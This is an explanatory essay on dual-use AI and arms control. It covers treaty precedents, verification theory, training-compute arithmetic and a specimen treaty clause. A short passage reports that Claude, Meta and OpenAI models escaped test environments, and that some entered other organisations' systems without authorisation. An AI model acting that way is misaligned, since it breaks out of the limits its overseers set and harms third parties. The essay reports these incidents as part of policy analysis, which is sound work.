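# Dual-use AI: telling civilian work from prohibited work

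## Dual use, and what a rule on AI would have to tell apart

Dual-use technology has both permitted and prohibited applications. Chlorine purifies drinking water, but it has also been used to kill soldiers. A nuclear reactor can supply a city with electricity and can also produce plutonium for a bomb. Artificial intelligence (AI) is also dual-use. Laboratories and armed forces use the same chips, data centres, models and research as the makers of commercial chatbots, and these could also support projects that a future international agreement might ban. Governments have half a century of experience with such bans in chemistry, biology and nuclear physics, but very little with AI.

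### One data centre in one week

A data centre with 24,000 specialised chips might serve three customers in the same week. A software company trains a commercial language model on 20,000 of the chips. A pharmaceutical firm uses a few hundred to look for molecules that might bind to a certain protein. A defence ministry rents some of the rest to run a model that summarises field reports.

The chips are processors that carry out very many multiplications at once, and most descend from graphics cards. A cluster is a group of chips with connections fast enough for them to work on one problem together. The software company wants its cluster to produce a file of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model responds to whatever a user types. The weights come from a training run, in which the cluster feeds examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the right answer,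 adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this for days or months.

Engineers measure the work in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of them one addition or multiplication. For language models a common estimate is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

where a token is a word or a piece of a word in the training text. A model with 100 billion weights and 8 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, 20,000 chips finish the job in a week.

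Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a particular task. On 100 million tokens, the same formula gives 6 × 10^19 FLOP, one eighty-thousandth of the original run, which eight chips could do in about five hours. Running the model, or inference, takes roughly two FLOP per weight for each token, so one chip can do the arithmetic for a page of text in less than a second. The weights take up about 200 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. Anyone who has that file can copy the model, run it and fine-tune it elsewhere. This matters most for a foundation model, a large model trained on data so broad that it can be adapted to many tasks, including ones its makers did not foresee.

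Suppose an inspector from an international agency visits during that week. Satellite images would already have shown the size of the building, the cooling equipment and the power lines, from which the inspector could estimate an electricity demand of 30 to 40 megawatts. Inside, the inspector could count the racks, read the model and serial numbers of the chips, and follow the cables to see which chips form one cluster. The operator's records would show who rented which machines and for how long. Measurements of power and network traffic would help distinguish training from inference, since a training run keeps thousands of chips busy in step for days, whereas inference for the public splits into small jobs whose number rises and falls with demand.

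So the inspector could say with fair confidence that somebody had carried out a large training run, and who had paid for it. It is much harder to establish what the work was. A search for molecules that bind to a protein involves the same arithmetic whether the aim is to heal or to poison. The ministry's job looks like the traffic of any bank or insurer with a lot of documents to read. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell the military use of a technology from the civilian use. It is low for this building unless the inspector can also see software and data, which the customers have both commercial and military reasons to refuse.

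### Three pairs that do not coincide

Export-control law usually defines dual-use items as goods, software and technology that can serve both civil and military ends. That definition suits an official deciding on a licence, but it is too narrow for a ban because it combines three separate distinctions: civilian versus military, permitted versus prohibited, and harmless versus catastrophic.

A project is civilian or military depending on who carries it out and for whom, but whether it is permitted depends on the text of a rule, which can allow military work and prohibit civilian work. No agreement forbids the ministry's summaries, although they are a military use. The treaty on chemical weapons even lets armies make small amounts of nerve agent to test their gas masks. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, excludes systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security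 purposes, so a recruiter's software faces obligations that a targeting system does not. If states agreed to cap the size of training runs, the software company could break the rule while the ministry, with its few chips, complied.

War makes the civilian label even less reliable. Mahmood (2026) writes in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, an opinion article in a Pakistani newspaper, that Ukrainian drones have struck three data centres belonging to Yandex, the Russian search company, and did considerable damage to Russia's AI programme. The data centres used Nvidia A100 chips, an ordinary commercial product. Ukraine's planners presumably cared more about what the computers could do for the Russian state than about who owned them.

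The customer and purpose of AI work do not determine whether it causes harm. Several recent accidents began in commercial testing. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) recounts that Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents in which their models had gone beyond the test environment. The developers were civilian and the purpose was evaluation, so a rule that covered only military customers or hostile aims would have missed all of these cases.

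For a ban, dual use therefore has a broader meaning than it does for a licensing official. An item or activity is dual-use if it has both permitted applications, which may be civilian, scientific or protective, and prohibited ones, which may be military or catastrophic. The drafters of the agreement decide which applications to permit and which to prohibit, and they can do so in more than one way.

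### Three treaties and four kinds of rule

Most of the precedents come from three treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague verifies compliance through declarations by member states and inspections of military and industrial sites.

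The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons, but it has no inspectorate.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five states as nuclear-armed and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. Those members keep the right to civilian nuclear energy, and in return they accept inspections in which the International Atomic Energy Agency accounts for their nuclear material.

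A drafter who wants to put AI under a rule of this sort has four ways to draw the line.

A rule can cover specific objects, as American export controls on AI chips do. Officials specify the hardware, and a seller needs a licence to ship it. In November 2026, Nvidia's second-tier H200 was the most advanced chip Chinese customers could buy under licence, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An inspector can check compliance with such a rule by reading labels and counting. But all three customers in the data centre above use the same chips, so the rule would treat the drug search and the ministry the same way.

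The chemical and biological weapons treaties define what they prohibit by purpose. Their definitions cover any agent that a permitted purpose does not justify, a test usually called the general purpose criterion. Chlorine is lawful at a waterworks, but in a shell it is a chemical weapon. Such a rule leaves useful work alone and needs no revision when somebody invents a new agent, but it requires inspectors to find out what people intend. In the data centre, an inspector would have to ask the pharmaceutical firm why it wants those molecules and then judge the answer.

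A third possibility is to set a level of capability or scale above which obligations begin. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. This threshold applies whatever the model is for. The week's training run, at 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, would stay below it, but a fifteen-day run on the same chips would not. An inspector can estimate FLOP from the chips used and the hours they ran, both of which are visible. Capability is closer to what people fear, but measuring it requires running and testing the model.

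Finally, a rule can forbid conduct. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, whether a state is testing a warhead or excavating a harbour. Other countries can detect such an explosion from a distance, but few acts in AI are as easy to detect. If a treaty required a person to approve any attack launched by an AI system, the evidence would be in the command post and its software, and inspecting the data centre would not show whether a state was complying.

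In practice, agreements mix these methods. The CWC, for instance, pairs its definition by purpose with published lists of chemicals that inspectors use to decide where to look. The choice of method still matters because each requires proof of something different: labels, motives, measurements or behaviour.

### International commitments in December 2026

The existing commitments on AI are recent and mostly voluntary. The best known is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. In American documents, "super intelligence" now covers AI in general, because an executive order Trump signed the same day, described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

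The Accord has one page of text and one of signatures, and it concerns companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most capable models of the day. By Mascellino's account, each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use, with attention to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats. Companies should also prevent their models from breaking into computer systems. A separate internal team should check that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor should assess them as well. The team and the auditor report to an independent committee of the company's board, which has to make sure that problems get fixed.

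The Accord has no legal force and creates no new regulatory requirements, though its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump told reporters that the Accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

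Mahmood rightly objects that the Accord leaves out autonomous weapons, including drones, and does not compel its signatories to act. The complaint that it also neglects AI agents capable of cyberattacks goes too far, because the Accord has a clause on models that break into systems. The more important gap for dual use is that, according to published accounts, the Accord prohibits no model, training run or customer. The auditors' findings go to the company's own directors, so a foreign government could not learn from them what a data centre did in a given week.

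The United States and China have also reached understandings with each other. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and that military AI should be developed prudently. The two countries reached another understanding during Xi's state visit to the United States of 23 to 25 September 2026. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists, as the seventh of eight items, an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. A comparison in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the American text is nearly identical, except that it uses "SI" and places the next exchange "by" rather than "in" November. The two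 governments promised to communicate, but neither accepted a limit on what it may build.

A November 2026 understanding between the US and China sets a loose limit that extends beyond nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described the result on television. He said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". These are different rules, because a machine that picks out one truck for a drone to hit makes a military decision, but few military staffs would call the strike a major action. Bessent later said, in wording AsiaOne also quotes, that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, which favours the narrower reading that covers only major actions. It is also unclear what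 counts as involvement, since an officer who approves a hundred targets in ten minutes is involved in some sense. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work. The arrangement is a rule about conduct, and it would leave all three customers of the data centre free to continue their work.

Wider agreements are rarer. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI and human rights for signature in 2024, but it does not cover national defence. At the AI summit in India in February 2026, the American delegation spoke of "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The United States' strictest measures towards China are export controls, which legally bind sellers and do not need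 China's consent. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened them again and extended them to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power.

Mahmood doubts that this can produce a real treaty. According to estimates in the article, China produces about 4 per cent as much AI computing power as the United States, and American laboratories are six to twelve months ahead. Some in Washington want to extend the lead to as much as two years before negotiating, because they believe Beijing would then accept worse terms. Mahmood responds that past arms control agreements between two powers, such as SALT II and New START, capped both sides at equal levels, and argues that no weaker state has ever signed away its ability to develop a critical technology while a stronger one kept its advantage.

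This may well hold for deals between two rivals, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a large exception among deals between many states. Under it, five countries kept their nuclear weapons and more than 180 others promised not to acquire any, in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of negotiations on disarmament. That access left some of those others with reactors, and a few with enrichment plants as well, so inspectors have had to tell civilian from military use ever since.

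## How hard it is to tell the civilian from the military use of a technology

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, yet most governments with such plants let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect them. Between 1978 and 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union tried three times to ban weapons that attack satellites, and failed each time partly because neither side could tell such a weapon from an ordinary spacecraft. Both technologies are dual-use, so dual use alone cannot explain why governments reached an agreement on only one of them.

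Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, begin with a problem common to all arms control. An agreement has to let each side see enough to catch a violation, but whatever an inspector sees may also help a rival plan an attack. They argue that the severity of this problem depends on two properties of the technology, which they call distinguishability and integration.

### What raises the need for inspections, and what raises their price

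How easily observers can tell military from civilian use depends on four factors. The first is physical difference. A battleship has large guns and heavy armour, which a cargo ship lacks, but many of the agents that matter in biological warfare are microscopic and also have peaceful uses. The second is the development pathway. The more equipment and technique the two uses share, the longer a weapons programme can pass for a civilian one. In the nuclear case, the two routes overlap until engineers start to build the explosive device. The third is deployment, because armies hide missiles in remote silos while space agencies launch from well-known pads. The fourth is the speed of conversion. If a state needs years to turn a civilian product into a weapon, other states have years to notice.

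The idea of telling civilian from military uses adapts the older theory of the security dilemma, in which a state arms to defend itself and its neighbours mistake this for preparation to attack. The question in that theory is whether outsiders can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) builds on earlier work by Volpe and argues that observers must establish that a capability is military before they can ask whether it is defensive. New technology can make that first step easier or harder. A 3D printer can make so many things that an inspector learns less from it than from a workshop full of casting moulds, but its files may record what it has made.

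Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by the range of tasks the technology performs (pervasiveness) and by how much it costs to make and deploy one more unit (marginal cost). Small drones are cheap and do hundreds of jobs, while nuclear technology is expensive and does very few, usually at dedicated sites.

Suppose several states agree to ban armed drones but allow unarmed ones. The two kinds look alike, so inspectors have to visit civilian drone factories. Low distinguishability therefore increases the monitoring that the agreement needs. Inside a factory, the inspectors also see the power systems of commercial products, which competitors would like to copy, and a production base that an enemy would like to bomb. High integration therefore makes each visit riskier for the inspected state. Inspecting a nuclear power station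 reveals much less about the rest of a country's forces. When West German officials discussed nuclear inspections with the United States in 1967, they worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but Vaynman and Volpe found no mention in the records of a security risk beyond the nuclear programme.

### Twenty-four technologies

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe graded every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform since about 1760. They checked their list against the text of all arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010. The list has 24 technologies but 29 episodes, because some technologies changed character over time and count more than once. They left out components such as semiconductors, "enablers" such as electricity, support systems such as railways, and the means of production. They graded each episode high or low on each of the two properties,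 which gives four groups.

| Civilian and military use | Breadth of use | Episodes | Examples | What the theory expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | 2 | Long-range rockets after 1970, spacecraft before 1970 | Few obstacles to agreement |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology, early rockets | Intrusive inspections of a limited range of activities |
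| Easy to tell apart | Wide | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Reliance on intelligence, or tightly restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Wide | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones, spacecraft after 1970 | A "dead zone" without workable agreements |

The results mostly fit the theory. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships without inspections, because intelligence services could recognise a warship under construction. The Biological Weapons Convention, the only notable agreement in the dead zone, has no inspectors, which also fits. The chemical industry reaches into most of the economy, but Vaynman and Volpe class chemistry as a narrow technology because chemical weapons had only a specialised role in armies. Wide civilian use made chemical inspections harder to negotiate but did not prevent them.

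This evidence calls for caution because the most favourable group contains only two episodes, and Vaynman and Volpe devised the grades used to test their own theory. Their prediction for narrow technologies whose civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart is also loose enough to fit opposite outcomes. They count both the success of nuclear inspections and the failure of a missile freeze in 1964 as support for it.

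### Rockets and satellites

In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union freeze their numbers of nuclear missiles and bombers, along with missile defences. Rockets made such a freeze difficult. American intelligence analysts had concluded in 1962 that they knew where the main Soviet space facilities were, but that the Soviet space programme and military shared boosters and launch sites.

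The American plan set no limit on space rockets, but it would have required each side to declare its factories for missiles and space boosters, give notice of every launch, and let foreign observers examine the vehicle beforehand. Each side would also have had to explain how it intended to use every space booster, so that nobody could stockpile them and convert them into missiles later. Moscow rejected the inspections, and the plan was never adopted.

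By the early 1970s, space launchers and missiles had become different, although their engineering principles were much the same. Space launchers became larger, mostly kept their liquid fuel, and stood for days on well-known pads while crews waited for good weather. Missiles had to survive an attack and fire at short notice, so armies put them in hardened silos and later on mobile launchers. In the SALT talks of that decade, which limited long-range missiles, the United States stopped asking for inspections and relied on satellites and other intelligence.

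Better satellites and a more even nuclear balance probably helped as well. Vaynman and Volpe reply that a 1971 American intelligence estimate attributed the change to differences between the rockets themselves and did not mention better cameras. Their own appendix contains more awkward evidence. American officials privately doubted their own government's 1964 proposal because inspections of the part of a missile that carries the warhead might reveal American designs, and they decided that inspections of the facilities producing it would not serve American interests. Under Vaynman and Volpe's theory, this fear of disclosure should have been manageable for a technology with so few uses.

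The separation between Iran's civilian and military launches may not last. Iran launched a satellite from a mobile launcher in 2020, and in 2022 it used solid-fuelled rockets both for satellite launches and in missile development. Observers can still tell the two apart, but the differences are smaller than in the Soviet case.

Civilian and military spacecraft became harder to tell apart. Early spy satellites usually flew over the poles, and in 1969 an American analyst showed that anyone who knew the signs could often identify a Soviet satellite from public information about its orbit and radio signals. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, needed no inspections. But in the 1970s, space stations made rendezvous and docking a regular part of civilian spaceflight, and a craft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly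 asked to add the American space shuttle to the list of banned weapons. The Americans refused but struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless.

By then satellites also guided conventional forces and served shipping companies and surveyors, so an inspection would have revealed far more than in 1960. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that the information inspections disclosed could create "an unacceptable risk".

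The superpowers reached other arms agreements while their satellite talks were failing, which weakens the usual explanation that bad relations caused the failures. They signed the second SALT agreement in June 1979, during one round of stalled satellite talks, and agreed to detailed inspections of intermediate-range missiles in 1987, during another. This is the most persuasive evidence in the study because it compares the same two rivals across different technologies. It isn't conclusive, since the superpowers may also have wanted a satellite ban less than they wanted limits on missiles.

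### Why AI might be in the dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe apply the theory to AI only in their conclusion. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. States will limit military AI only if they can check that their rivals comply.
2. Military AI systems will probably look like civilian ones, because any sign of their use lies deep in their code.
3. Inspectors would therefore need access to the inner workings of those systems.
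4. Armed forces and companies will build AI into so many other things that even a brief look at the algorithms could expose weaknesses in weapons or secrets of commercial products.
5. States will refuse that access, so agreements to limit military AI will fail.

Some researchers expect civilian and military uses of AI to remain hard to tell apart even when those uses are better understood. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) is more pessimistic and rates the two as "inseparable". It rates nuclear technology as having limited separability, because outsiders can partly observe enrichment. The rating of AI is a qualitative judgement made without measurement.

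Vaynman and Volpe recommend that states regulate behaviour instead of capabilities. A state would then watch for the effects of forbidden acts, without needing to know what its rival had built. Vaynman and Volpe admit that states could respond only after the damage was done. Waiting may be tolerable for an attack on a satellite or a computer network, but it is a poor choice if the danger is a catastrophe from which nobody recovers.

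Vaynman and Volpe's historical evidence bears less on AI than it seems to, because they describe AI as an enabling technology and excluded enabling technologies from their dataset. In the appendix, they graded a few excluded items and rated both semiconductors and high-performance computers as widely used and hard to sort into civilian and military uses. No arms control agreement limits either technology, but Vaynman and Volpe rightly don't count this as support for their theory, because states had little reason to want such limits in the first place. The theory therefore remains untested on enabling technologies such as AI.

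They also give AI a single grade. Under their codebook, researchers should look for subsets of a technology that might score differently, which is why machine guns are treated separately from other firearms. For nuclear technology, they graded the capacity to produce fissile material, a means of production they included because bombs depend on it. Applying the same care to AI would mean separate grades for a drone's targeting software, a chatbot, and the cluster of chips that trains a large model.

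### Dividing AI into stages

Hickey, who works at OpenAI, keeps the two concepts but assesses distinguishability at four points in the life of a foundation model: inputs, capabilities, use cases and deployment.

Hickey rates the distinguishability of AI's inputs as low for data, very low for algorithms and "low/medium" for compute. Data and algorithms rate so low because civilian and military developers can use the same text and methods. The most advanced chips are easier to trace, because one company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to print them. But it is easier to recognise a training run than to tell what it is for. Military equipment in the field often needs tough, reliable chips more than fast ones, which is a clue to their use, but military research and intelligence analysis can run on the same chips as commercial work.

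The more general a model's capabilities are, the harder it is to distinguish its uses. Hickey's example is the American missile defence system Aegis, which can stop short- and medium-range missiles. By Hickey's account, Vladimir Putin supported its deployment in the Black Sea in 2009 because it would do little against Russian missiles and so was plausibly meant for Iran's. A general model that predicts the path of one class of missile may be able to predict the paths of others, so it offers less reassurance about its intended use, although new interceptors would still take years to build.

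Use cases include the equipment and software around the model. Hickey gives the only "high" rating to hardware, because a missile launcher is recognisable whatever program it runs, and rates software "medium".

At deployment, how hard it is to tell civilian from military use depends on how specialised the military version is and how much civilian progress spills over into it. Hickey expresses the spillover as the ratio y/x, where an x per cent improvement in civilian models produces a y per cent improvement in military capability. When the ratio is close to 1, civilian progress improves military capability almost equally, and an outsider can hardly separate the two. In July 2024 Hickey judged the ratio to be low, because models were not yet reliable enough for most military work, and expected it to rise as they improved.

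These ratings point to a difficulty for anyone drafting a ban. Military use is easiest to recognise in the finished weapon, but states guard their weapons closely, and an operator can replace the model inside one with a software update. Chips in a data centre are much easier to find and count, but counting them reveals little about what they are used for.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) accepts that arms control for AI in general would probably fail, but makes an exception for artificial superintelligence, which it assumes would give its owner a decisive advantage over every other military. Building a superintelligence would require the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and no economy can depend on one before it exists. States could further reduce the exposure of military secrets by keeping the training clusters away from the computers that run military AI.

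The point about size is sound, at least while training needs enormous sites. *The Manhattan Trap* concedes that better algorithms, or training spread over many locations, could change this. But the largest data centres also train commercial models, so an observer who can recognise a huge training run may still be unable to tell whether it is meant to produce superintelligence or a new chatbot. Superintelligence is not yet part of the economy, but this doesn't help inspectors much, because the data centres they would inspect are already in commercial use. The argument therefore supports a limit on the size of all training runs more strongly than it supports a ban on one kind of project.

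### What inspectors would learn from a training cluster

The nuclear record is somewhat encouraging about whether states would allow such inspections. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, examined how states have checked compliance with non-proliferation treaties, limits on American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest widely used system for each kind of agreement has no known major failure, though weaker predecessors did fail. Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon through a secret programme in buildings next to those that inspectors visited, and the programme was exposed only through Iraq's defeat in the 1991 war. Governments then pushed for inspectors to look for undeclared sites as well as inspect declared ones. As Baker acknowledges, the good record rests on few known attempts to cheat. It would also omit any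 violation that was never discovered.

Baker is optimistic about AI only when it is trained on thousands of specialised chips, and only if those chips contain some mechanism for verification, such as a log that nobody can alter without leaving traces. States would also have to prepare affordable ways to check the chips without exposing the owner's secrets, and set up a first, incomplete inspection system that they could extend when the politics allowed. Baker argues that the main obstacles would then be no worse than ones that nuclear negotiators overcame. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and under the New START treaty of 2010, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design.

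Protecting secrets with a cover of that sort was fairly easy, because there was little beneath it except a nuclear weapon. In a data centre, the evidence of a violation may sit on the same machines as a company's trade secrets and a ministry's intelligence work. Baker's methods would have to protect those secrets through engineering, whereas nuclear sites could rely on isolation. Baker also notes that enrichment scatters particles which inspectors can detect at a distance, that AI has no obvious equivalent, and that nuclear inspectors never had to find a violation in software.

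*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a similar objection. Nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm independently, whereas researchers who study the inside of AI models cannot yet produce evidence that all their colleagues would accept. This objection is strong against any treaty that depends on predicting what a model will do, but weaker against one that counts chips and the hours they run, because those are also physical quantities.

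Inspectors could perhaps leave most civilian data centres alone if states trusted their intelligence services to find every important military site. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of devices that could check or restrict how AI chips are used, suggests that states may often have this trust. But some dangerous military uses may not need any site that is easy to detect. In that case, the devices might block certain work on ordinary chips, such as training on hazardous biological data, and confine it to controlled facilities.

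In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) places a large training cluster between a missile silo and a fermenter. A silo is big, stays where it is and has one purpose. A fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, often in a plant full of unrelated commercial secrets. The cluster resembles the silo in its size, its demand for power and its dependence on a few suppliers, but like the fermenter, it has both civilian and military uses.

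Daley tests this on an imagined agreement under which the United States and China must declare every training run above a certain size in advance and allow monitoring. To confirm a run stayed below that size, a monitor might want to know how many chips the operator has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are working on. The answers would also show how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which buildings do national security work. In the data centre with three customers, the monitor might have to examine the ministry's machines just to check that they were not being used for the software company's run.

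Better instruments do not necessarily solve this problem. An AI system that can detect a hidden training run can also infer a laboratory's timetable from harmless-looking records, including ones a rival has stored for years. According to Daley, the inspected state will respond by releasing less. Its rival will then have more doubts and ask for more access, while domestic opponents of the agreement cite those doubts as proof that verification is impossible. Daley proposes "filterability", which means that the equipment should separate evidence of compliance from everything else and the inspected state should be able to check what the monitor took and kept. Daley says it is conjecture whether this can work against a determined government. The imagined agreement also assumes that both sides value early warning, but a country that expects a lasting lead from winning the race would not.

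Even good detection equipment leaves some doubt, and governments have to decide how much doubt they can accept. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but neither government based its number on seismology. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

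## Bans on purposes instead of objects

In January 1922, experts at the Washington Naval Conference concluded that states could not limit the manufacture of poison gases, because industry used several of them in peacetime and nobody could supervise research that might discover new ones. According to *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a history on the disarmament blog The Trench, the experts wanted to forbid only gas attacks on cities and other large groups of non-combatants. The diplomats went further and banned all use of gas in war. Their treaty never took effect, but the Geneva Protocol of 1925 contained a similar ban.

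Neither text dealt with factories or stockpiles. Experts at the League of Nations needed several more years to find a way to cover these without closing the chemical industry. Their solution was to ban certain purposes instead of the substances themselves. This idea is called the general purpose criterion, and its first complete version appeared in a draft treaty for the disarmament conference of 1932–34. That conference failed, but negotiators later put the criterion into the BWC and then the CWC.

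### The wording of the two treaties

Article II of the CWC defines a toxic chemical broadly, as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. All toxic chemicals, and the precursors that react to form them, are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". This exception holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes", so a permitted intention is not enough to make a stock lawful.

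The treaty permits four groups of purposes:

- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful activities
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military purposes that do not use toxicity as a method of warfare, such as fuel
- law enforcement, including riot control

Shells and spray tanks are chemical weapons only if they were designed specifically to cause harm by releasing toxic chemicals. Ordinary artillery and aircraft can also deliver gas, but the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* confirms that they fall outside the definition.

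Article I of the BWC, by contrast, bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive medicine, protection or other peaceful purposes. This part of the article does not mention intention, so a government that holds a tonne of anthrax cannot defend itself merely by denying hostile plans. It would need to show a peaceful use that justifies that quantity.

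*Memorandum submitted by Professor J P Perry Robinson*, written for a British parliamentary inquiry in 2000, gives two reasons why the negotiators of the CWC chose to ban purposes: many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses, and a treaty that only listed chemicals would go out of date as science advanced.

In 2018, Russian agents tried to kill a former spy in England with a Novichok nerve agent. The treaty's schedules did not then list any Novichok, and members agreed to add these agents only in 2019. The substance was still a chemical weapon because the attackers had no permitted purpose for it. Walker (2022), a former head of the British Foreign Office's arms control research unit, calls the treaty "future proof" for this reason in *The Chemical Weapons Convention was a long time in the making*. Walker explains that negotiators wrote the schedules to guide verification and never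 meant them to limit the ban.

### Types and quantities as evidence

Inspectors can weigh a stockpile and analyse a sample, even though they cannot measure intent. An army needs only a small amount of nerve agent to test gas masks, so if inspectors find fifty tonnes, they can reject mask testing as the explanation.

One clause of the CWC sets a numerical threshold for this comparison. Its definition of a chemical weapons production facility covers plants that make any chemical suitable for weapons if the country's permitted uses of that chemical require no more than one tonne a year. The clause compares production with legitimate demand, which outsiders can estimate from what the country's industry makes and buys.

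The type of chemical can also contradict the stated purpose. The American analysis gives the example of police who want to use nerve gas to capture escaping prisoners. Law enforcement is a permitted purpose, but nerve gas is the wrong type of chemical for it.

States can take a long time to settle harder cases. In October 2002, Russian forces pumped a fentanyl-like aerosol into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hundreds of hostages, and about 130 hostages died. Russia could describe this as law enforcement. The treaty's members did not decide until December 2021 that using aerosols of chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement. In a statement to the members, *Advances in Artificial Intelligence and Challenges to the Convention*, Ghionis (2025) warned that some uses of AI may again blur the line between permitted and prohibited activities.

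### A specimen clause for AI

A drafter who copied the structure of the chemical definition might write:

> 1. No party shall develop, acquire, keep, transfer or use a prohibited AI system.
>
> 2. A prohibited AI system is:
>
> (a) any hazardous model, unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and scale fit that purpose; or
>
> (b) any software or equipment designed specifically to apply a hazardous model to a prohibited end.
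>
> 3. A hazardous model is any AI model that could give substantial help towards a prohibited end. The prohibited ends are making or using chemical or biological weapons, and disabling a population's power, water or hospitals.
>
> 4. The permitted purposes are peaceful activities, protection against the prohibited ends, military activities that do not serve those ends, and law enforcement.

Paragraph 3, like the definition of a toxic chemical, covers many harmless things. Almost any capable general model could help someone pursue a prohibited purpose, so the outcome usually depends on the exception in paragraph 2(a). Four cases show how well that exception works.

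The clause plainly allows a drug company to use a toxicity-prediction model to discard molecules that would poison patients. But Project Ploughshares' *The dilemma of dual-use AI* describes a drug-discovery model that suggested 40,000 possible chemical weapons in six hours, after researchers reversed part of its scoring to favor toxicity instead of penalizing it. They did this as a warning, which might count as protection. If someone else used the reversed model without that aim, it would be hard to defend as medical work, because treating patients doesn't require finding the most lethal molecules. The type of model is strong evidence of purpose here, but the number of molecules is not, since drug companies routinely screen millions.

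A state that used such a model to design a nerve agent for use in war would already be violating the CWC, which forbids developing chemical weapons by any method and helping anyone else to do so "in any way". The specimen clause adds a ban on the model itself, even before anyone has made a chemical.

A general coding model that is good at finding software flaws is a harder case. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, treated this skill as a security risk. Its definition of dual-use models, which *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) reproduces, includes models that could enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws. Under the specimen clause the model is lawful, because its developer sells it for programming, and programmers have to find flaws before they can repair them. Someone attacking a hospital may type the same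 request as a programmer. The clause prohibits that use, but the developer may be unable to tell the two customers apart. The evidence becomes clearer if the attacker builds a tool that carries the model's results into hospital networks, because paragraph 2(b) covers that tool.

The third model schedules deliveries of fuel, food and spare parts, and its maker sells it to an army. Scheduling these supplies is a permitted military purpose. Using the model to send nerve-gas shells to the front would be prohibited, and the CWC already bans "any military preparations to use chemical weapons". According to the American analysis, such preparations may include planning and organisation. The model's weights would be the same in both cases, and only the cargo would differ. Inspectors would therefore learn little from examining the model, and they would not need to examine it if they found the shells.

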